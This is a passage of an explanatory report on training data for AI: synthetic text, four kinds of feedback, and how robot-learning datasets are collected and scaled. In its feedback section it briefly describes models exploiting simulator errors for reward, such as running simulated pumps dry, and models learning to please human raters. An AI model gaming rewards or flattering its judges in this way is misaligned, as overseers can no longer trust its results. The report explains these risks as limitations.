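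Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of ordinary and synthetic text to test when synthetic text helps. Training only on web pages that a model had rewritten was no better than training on ordinary web pages. Models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster on the larger datasets. Models trained only on synthetic textbook-style passages did notably worse on many kinds of text. Forethought reported in September 2026 that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that keeps some human writing.

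A rewritten page contains no new facts about the world, so the benefit probably comes from the model learning more easily from several versions of the same information, much as a student might from two textbooks. This would fit the finding by Kim and colleagues that one small model kept most of the benefit of eight after training partly on text the eight had written. The boiler firm could use the technique to get more out of its two million records, but a thousand rewritten versions of a job sheet wouldn't reveal a meter reading that the engineer never wrote down.

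### Four kinds of feedback

Whether developers can make useful data for a task depends mainly on how they can find out that an attempt was good.

| Feedback | Examples | Data that developers can make | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact checker | Proofs, board games, well-tested code | Millions of checked attempts | The check may cover only part of what people want |
| A good simulator | Faults in a simulated heating system, extreme weather | Millions of simulated attempts | The model may learn the simulator's mistakes |
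| A slow real outcome | Boiler repairs, drug trials, sepsis treatment | Only what people or machines try in the world | Few rounds of learning |
| Only opinion | Essays, logos, choice of research questions | Attempts scored by people or by a model of their preferences | The model may learn to please the judges |

Simulators are harder to use for training models than they might seem. Hobson pointed out that a human engineer runs a simulation to learn something, and so stays within the conditions where it is accurate. A model in training is rewarded for a high score and will exploit any error that produces one. If a simulated pump can run dry without damage, a model trained to heat a house quickly may learn to run pumps dry. The simulator therefore has to be accurate even in conditions that a sensible engineer would avoid, and still run fast enough for millions of trials. For some tasks, as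 Reed argues about markets, nobody can build such a simulator, because the information it would need doesn't exist until people act.

Waiting for real outcomes limits how many rounds of attempting, checking and retraining a system can complete, as well as how many examples it gets. If it takes three weeks to learn whether a repair has lasted, the boiler firm can complete about 17 rounds in a year. Sharing results with 500 other firms would give it far more examples in each round, but no more rounds. By contrast, AlphaZero's software updated its chess network 700,000 times in nine hours, using games from the latest version throughout.

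People's opinions are quick to collect by comparison. Reinforcement learning on their preferences helped make chatbots useful, and in experiments by Yin and colleagues it improved open-ended answers more than any other training did. But it can't reliably teach a model to do better than the raters can recognise. For example, they may give an elegant legal argument full marks because they didn't notice that it overlooks a clause.

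One job can involve all four kinds of feedback. A programmer's code has to pass its tests, handle a simulated surge of customers, keep real customers for a year, and make sense to the next programmer. AI could become superhuman at passing tests, which can be checked exactly, while remaining ordinary at the rest. People would then disagree about whether it was good at programming.

Better measurement can also change the kind of feedback a task has. Linking repeat visits to the original jobs would give the boiler firm a real outcome within weeks, and a temperature sensor on the hot-water pipe would show within minutes whether the hot water was back. The sensor would be a nearly exact check on whether the repair had worked, but not on whether it would last the winter.

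## Robotics: a domain that began without a stock of data

A temperature sensor can show the boiler firm within minutes whether a repair has worked, but someone still has to fit the part. A robot would have to learn the movements from examples, and the firm has none. Its manual might include the instruction "release the clip and pull out the valve", but not how hard to pull. A video would show the engineer's hands but not how much force she used.

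A training example for a robot has to pair what the robot senses with what it does next. West's *The data layer tax for robot learning* lists what an example for a humanoid might contain: frames from head and wrist cameras, the positions and speeds of more than 30 joints, the state of the grippers, an instruction in words, and the next 50 to 100 actions. The model learns to predict the actions from everything else. At 50 actions a second, each example covers one or two seconds.

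Language models learn in much the same way, but people had already written trillions of words for other reasons. There was no similar stock of robot data, such as joint angles, online. Factories had little useful data either, even though five million industrial robots were at work in 2025, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Most of those robots repeat a few fixed movements, such as welding the same seam, and their owners save little of the data.

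### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or look at the training data of a large vision-language model. He doesn't set out the steps, but a rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take about 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without sleeping. The largest dataset then reported from remote-controlled robots contained about one year of data, which many robots working at once had collected in slightly less than a year. At this rate, collecting a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

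The estimate assumes that robots need as many hours of experience as language models need of reading, but nobody knows whether they do. An hour of video contains far more detail than an hour of text, though much of it is repetitive. The estimate also counts only recordings that include a robot's motor commands, and it assumes that the pace of collection stays the same. Goldberg was describing the current pace, not predicting that it would last. If 440,000 people each steered a robot for 2,000 hours in a year, they would produce 100,000 years of data, so closing the gap is mostly a matter of cost.

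### Steering robots and letting them practise

The most direct way to collect data is remote operation, in which a person guides a robot through a task while a computer records its camera footage and joint movements. The recordings match what the robot can do because they come from that robot. But Potter notes that every hour of recording occupies both a robot and a person, that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that apparently only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

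The Chinese company Maniformer, which collects and sells robot data, has studied these problems using records from more than 200,000 hours of collection. Its *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) reports that six operators sped up from about 180 to 400 successfully handled items an hour to 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks. Robots also copy their operators' clumsiness. When 80 percent of the demonstrations for one task contained pauses and detours, the trained robot reproduced about 90 percent of the extra distance and took 32.6 seconds to do the task instead of 25.3.

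Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model whose training data includes such attempts, even poor ones. Labels for speed and quality let the model learn from a slow attempt without copying its pace. The company had earlier used reinforcement learning to train separate models to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes. Recordings of their practice helped the new model match their performance.

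However, a physical robot has to practise in real time. If folding a towel takes 30 seconds, a robot working day and night folds about a million towels a year. It would need about 42 years to make 44 million attempts, the number of chess games that AlphaZero played in nine hours. Someone also has to unfold the towels, judge the results and repair whatever breaks.

### Simulated hands and real friction

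Simulation removes the wait, and it works well for walking. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot controller that the company trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. The company varied the conditions widely between environments so that the real world would be just one more variation, and the controller then worked directly on real robots.

Goldberg thinks hands are much harder to simulate than legs. Grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with the microscopic surface of an object, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. In November 2026, *机器人低质数据泛滥* (彭海斌, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, found that simulators handle rigid robot arms well but are still inaccurate for poured water, towels and clothes.

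Skills learned under one set of physical conditions can also fail under others. *RoboTwin-Phys* (2026) tested five leading robot models on simulated tasks. The models succeeded 77 to 93 percent of the time when only the scene's appearance and layout varied, but 32 to 44 percent when 13 physical properties varied too. Training on more varied physics might recover some of the loss, but the result suggests that a robot's success in many different-looking kitchens is weak evidence that it can handle a heavier pan.

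### Filming people at work

People already do most of the jobs that companies want robots to learn, so filming them is the cheapest way to collect data. Goldberg was sceptical of existing video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but software can't reliably recover exact finger movements from a flat picture. Companies have since turned to new recordings from head-mounted cameras, sensor gloves and hand-held grippers, which capture movement more precisely. But the movements are still those of a human body, which has different joints from a robot's and sends no motor commands that a robot could copy.

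EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert in China who estimated that each hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, a million hours would cost 600 million to 800 million yuan, very roughly $100 million. Goldberg's 100,000 years of data would cost close to 900 times as much.

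The volumes have grown quickly:

| Collection | Source of the data | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest remote-control set Goldberg knew of, 2025 | Remote operation | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Ambi Robotics, 2025 | Robots sorting parcels | about 190,000 | 22 |
| Maniformer, November 2026 | Remote operation | over 200,000 | 23 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | Wearable devices on people | over 500,000 | 57 |
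| Several companies' claims, November 2026 | Recordings of people | about 1 million | 114 |

(Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics. Generalist is a company that builds general-purpose robot models.)

Some buyers now want ten million hours of footage, according to 彭海斌. But Maniformer's chairman, Yao Maoqing, confirmed that one company could use only 10 to 20 percent of the million hours it bought. If that footage cost 100 yuan an hour to capture, each usable hour cost 500 to 1,000 yuan before anyone prepared it. Yao says the market has far too many recordings of people folding clothes, which are easy to make, and that some sellers resell old footage cheaply.

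The robot maker Figure has reported the fastest data collection. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026), the company says its dataset, Index, gains 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, 2,100 times real time, it would collect 100,000 years of data in about 48 years. Whether such data closes Goldberg's gap depends on how well human movements transfer to robots.

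### What more human video buys

Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA measured this directly. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video, then had them predict the hand movements in videos they had never seen. The error closely followed the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

where L is the average squared error and ln is the natural logarithm. The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so D must be in thousands of hours. On that reading, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

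Each doubling of the hours of data lowers the error by about 0.002. Zheng and colleagues see "no evidence of diminishing returns", but the formula implies them. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each extra hour lowers the error by a tenth as much. Unlike the power laws for language models, the formula also has the error reaching zero, at about three million hours. Some error will always remain because people don't all move alike, so the curve has to flatten before then, and the formula can't be used to plan a purchase of ten million hours.

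Models with lower error also performed better on real robots. The researchers gave each model some robot demonstrations of five delicate tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) found a similar trend while keeping the robot and simulation data fixed. Success on four tasks rose with each increase in human video, from none to 7,831 hours.

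The method in *EgoScale* reduced the need for robot data but did not remove it. For most tasks, people recorded 100 demonstrations by operating the robot remotely, though rolling up a shirt took only 20. The method also included a middle stage of training, which used 50 hours of data from people and four hours from robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes. After that stage, a model given one robot demonstration and 100 human ones succeeded 88 percent of the time at folding shirts and 55 percent at opening water bottles. Models that skipped either the human video or the middle stage failed.

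### Unfamiliar homes, tasks and robots

In September 2026, Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes near San Francisco that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. The company counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a person stepping in for safety, so a robot that put away 12 of 13 toys failed. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56 percent. A model with the same task-specific training but no pretraining on Index had a success rate of 9 percent.

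The robots had practised all three tasks elsewhere, so the test covered new rooms and objects, not new skills. Index also contained similar activities. No single task made up more than 1.9 percent of it, but in a million hours that could still be 19,000 hours of, for example, people making beds. The 9 percent model began with random weights, so it was easy to beat. Figure's previous model, which needed data from the place where it would work, is a harder comparison. In unfamiliar homes, Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate with half as much task data.

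In *GEN-1* (2026), Generalist reports higher success rates on repetitive jobs. It pretrained a model on half a million hours of data from people wearing recording devices, with no robot data, then adapted it to each job with about one hour of robot data. On three jobs (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), models without pretraining succeeded 19 percent of the time on average, compared with 64 percent for the company's previous model and 99 percent for GEN-1. Generalist had also added reinforcement learning and improved its algorithms, so more data was only part of the change. The company says success rates on other tasks were below 99 percent.

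Generalist's next model needed even less instruction, according to *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026). A robot received one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and then attempted the task with no further training. It succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. Five minutes of data per task raised the success rate to 83 percent. A demonstration from a simulator sometimes worked too, although the model had never trained on simulated data.

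Skill can carry over to a different robot. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder reports that it succeeded 80 percent of the time, matching expert operators who were steering those arms through the task for the first time. The model did less well at loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. It did part of the job after several false starts, and needed step-by-step spoken instructions to do much better. When Physical Intelligence searched the training data, it found only two episodes of its own in which a robot handled an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset.

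The companies chose these tasks and ran these tests themselves, and almost all of the tasks take seconds or minutes. Within those limits, success rates have risen with pretraining at several laboratories that use different robots.

### A block outside the camera's view

Maniformer also tested whether a recording can look perfect and still leave out what a robot needs. Its researchers put a block where the robot's camera couldn't see it at first. The robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. Operators recorded demonstrations in three ways, and the researchers trained a model on each set and tested it 30 times:

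| How the operator worked | Robot chose the correct arm | Robot picked up and placed the block |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room and could see the block | 50% | 33% |
| Saw only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look before choosing | 100% | 60% |

All the demonstrations showed an operator reaching with the correct arm. But in the first set, the camera recorded the same view whether the block was on the left or the right. If half of those demonstrations use the left arm, the best prediction is 50 percent for each arm, a surprisal of one bit. A million more demonstrations like these would only make the model more certain of the 50 percent. In demonstrations where the robot looks first, the camera records the block's position before the operator chooses an arm, so the uncertainty can fall to zero.

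Restricting the operator to the robot's view had almost no effect, because an operator who already knew where the block was had no reason to look for it. The recordings had to show an operator searching for the block. The robot then learned to search by copying people who did, much as the agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained learned to experiment by watching an expert. It still failed to place the block in 40 percent of trials, usually because it handled the block badly rather than because it chose wrongly, and more demonstrations might well help with handling.

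This was one task with one model, and Maniformer sells carefully recorded data, so it benefits if buyers worry about quality. But the reasoning doesn't depend on this sample, and the same flaw could affect any recording in which a worker acts on something she hears, feels or remembers. Recordings of an engineer who replaces a pump because she hears a faint grinding noise would teach a robot with no microphone to replace pumps at random.

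### Cars that collect their own data

Self-driving cars had an easier start. People drive with a wheel and pedals, so cameras and sensors can record the road and the driver's actions in the same kind of car that a computer will later control. Driving also largely involves avoiding contact with objects, so a simulator doesn't have to model how fingertips touch them.

Once self-driving cars are good enough to carry passengers, they collect data as they drive. Goldberg's example is Waymo, which runs robot taxis in several American cities. When a car encounters something unfamiliar, a human operator connects remotely to guide it. Goldberg calls the result a "data flywheel", in which working robots collect data that improves them and helps them learn related skills, such as merging onto a highway.

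A fleet of self-driving cars improves slowly at handling rare events because it seldom encounters them. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day will meet a once-in-ten-million-mile situation about every 100 days, and will need 27 years to collect 100 examples. A fleet ten times as large would need less than three years. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers also takes a lot of driving. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one before its owner could be 95 percent confident that its fatal crash rate is lower. That would take the smaller fleet more than eight years.

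A parcel-sorting robot can start work much sooner because its mistakes do little harm. Goldberg reports that Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels in 22 robot-years, or about 500 an hour each. Each machine drops a few parcels an hour, under 1 percent, and a person helps when it does. A home robot that fails at 44 percent of its chores is harder to sell, even with a person to help. 1X is trying anyway. Salvador reports that the company's NEO robot costs $20,000 and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar jobs. If enough people accept that arrangement, homes could start to supply data as roads do.

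### More engineering or more data

Goldberg agrees with Sutton that general learning methods will eventually win, and expects them to produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that investors will wait. For the next few years he recommends combining learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", in which separate modules estimate where objects are, plan a path and control the motors. Engineers can test and repair each module separately, and can often guarantee that it works. This makes robots reliable enough to sell, and once sold, they can collect data. Ambi works this way, and Goldberg has heard that Waymo does too. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over the same choice. Elon Musk and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect learning from data to produce robot surgeons or butlers within a few years.

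Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robotics will follow the same path as language models. He thinks the field is now roughly where language models were before 2024, when developers were still scaling up imitation and learning to choose their data. He calls robotics "science rich and data poor", because researchers already know from language models what to do with data once they have it. He points to GPT-6 Astra, which he says was the first public vision-language model pretrained on both first-person video and data from remotely operated robots. It could control robots on basic tasks without further training.

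But Vedder doesn't think imitation will be enough. Language models that only imitated were often confidently wrong, and he says reinforcement learning fixed most of that. Robots have the same trouble with reliability, and people can't stand by to correct them on every new task. He proposes rebuilding real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, letting robots practise there, and then returning them to the real world. This plan depends heavily on simulation, which Goldberg considers unreliable for hands and which still can't model a wet towel well.

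Commercial experience partly supports each of them. Physical Intelligence quotes a partner that uses its models to pack orders. The partner says that performance improves with more data instead of more engineering hours, and that each new model has been clearly better. This supports Vedder, but the partner also keeps a team of people who step in remotely, as Waymo and Ambi do. At BMW's factory in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours in 2025. Some of the engineering went into the building, where BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved 5G coverage.

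### Which view the record favours

So far, robotics mostly supports the data-scaling view of what happens once a domain has data. Error falls predictably as the amount of human video grows, and the learned skills carry over to new rooms, new objects and sometimes new robots. This is significant because robotics was the obvious place for the analogy with language to fail. But robotics became richer in data because companies decided to pay for recordings, so it doesn't support the assumption that a domain is either rich in data or isn't.

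Reed was right that this data didn't exist and that no amount of writing about laundry would replace it. But most of the new data has come from people wearing cameras rather than from deployed AI, which weakens his claim that only deployment can produce it. His view is stronger on reliability, since Generalist needed an hour of robot data per job to reach 99 percent reliability, and the best evidence about rare failures comes from cars and sorting machines in daily use.

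The efficient-learning view predicts that AI can learn a task from one short demonstration. GEN-1.5 could do this, but only after eight months of pretraining on an enormous dataset. Forethought allows for an inefficient method producing an efficient learner, so the result counts in its favour, but it is not evidence that a new method can do without the large dataset.

The hand-designed modules in Ambi's machines offer some support for the missing-structure view, and the block experiment shows that recordings of correct actions may not contain the reasons for them. But a better recording solved the hidden-block problem without anyone building in a concept of objects. The sharp performance drop in *RoboTwin-Phys* is better evidence for this view, because a model that had learned how weight and friction work should lose less performance when they change. If models trained on ten million hours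 of recordings of human hands still fail when a drawer sticks, that would be a reason to think that recordings alone aren't enough for models to learn physics.
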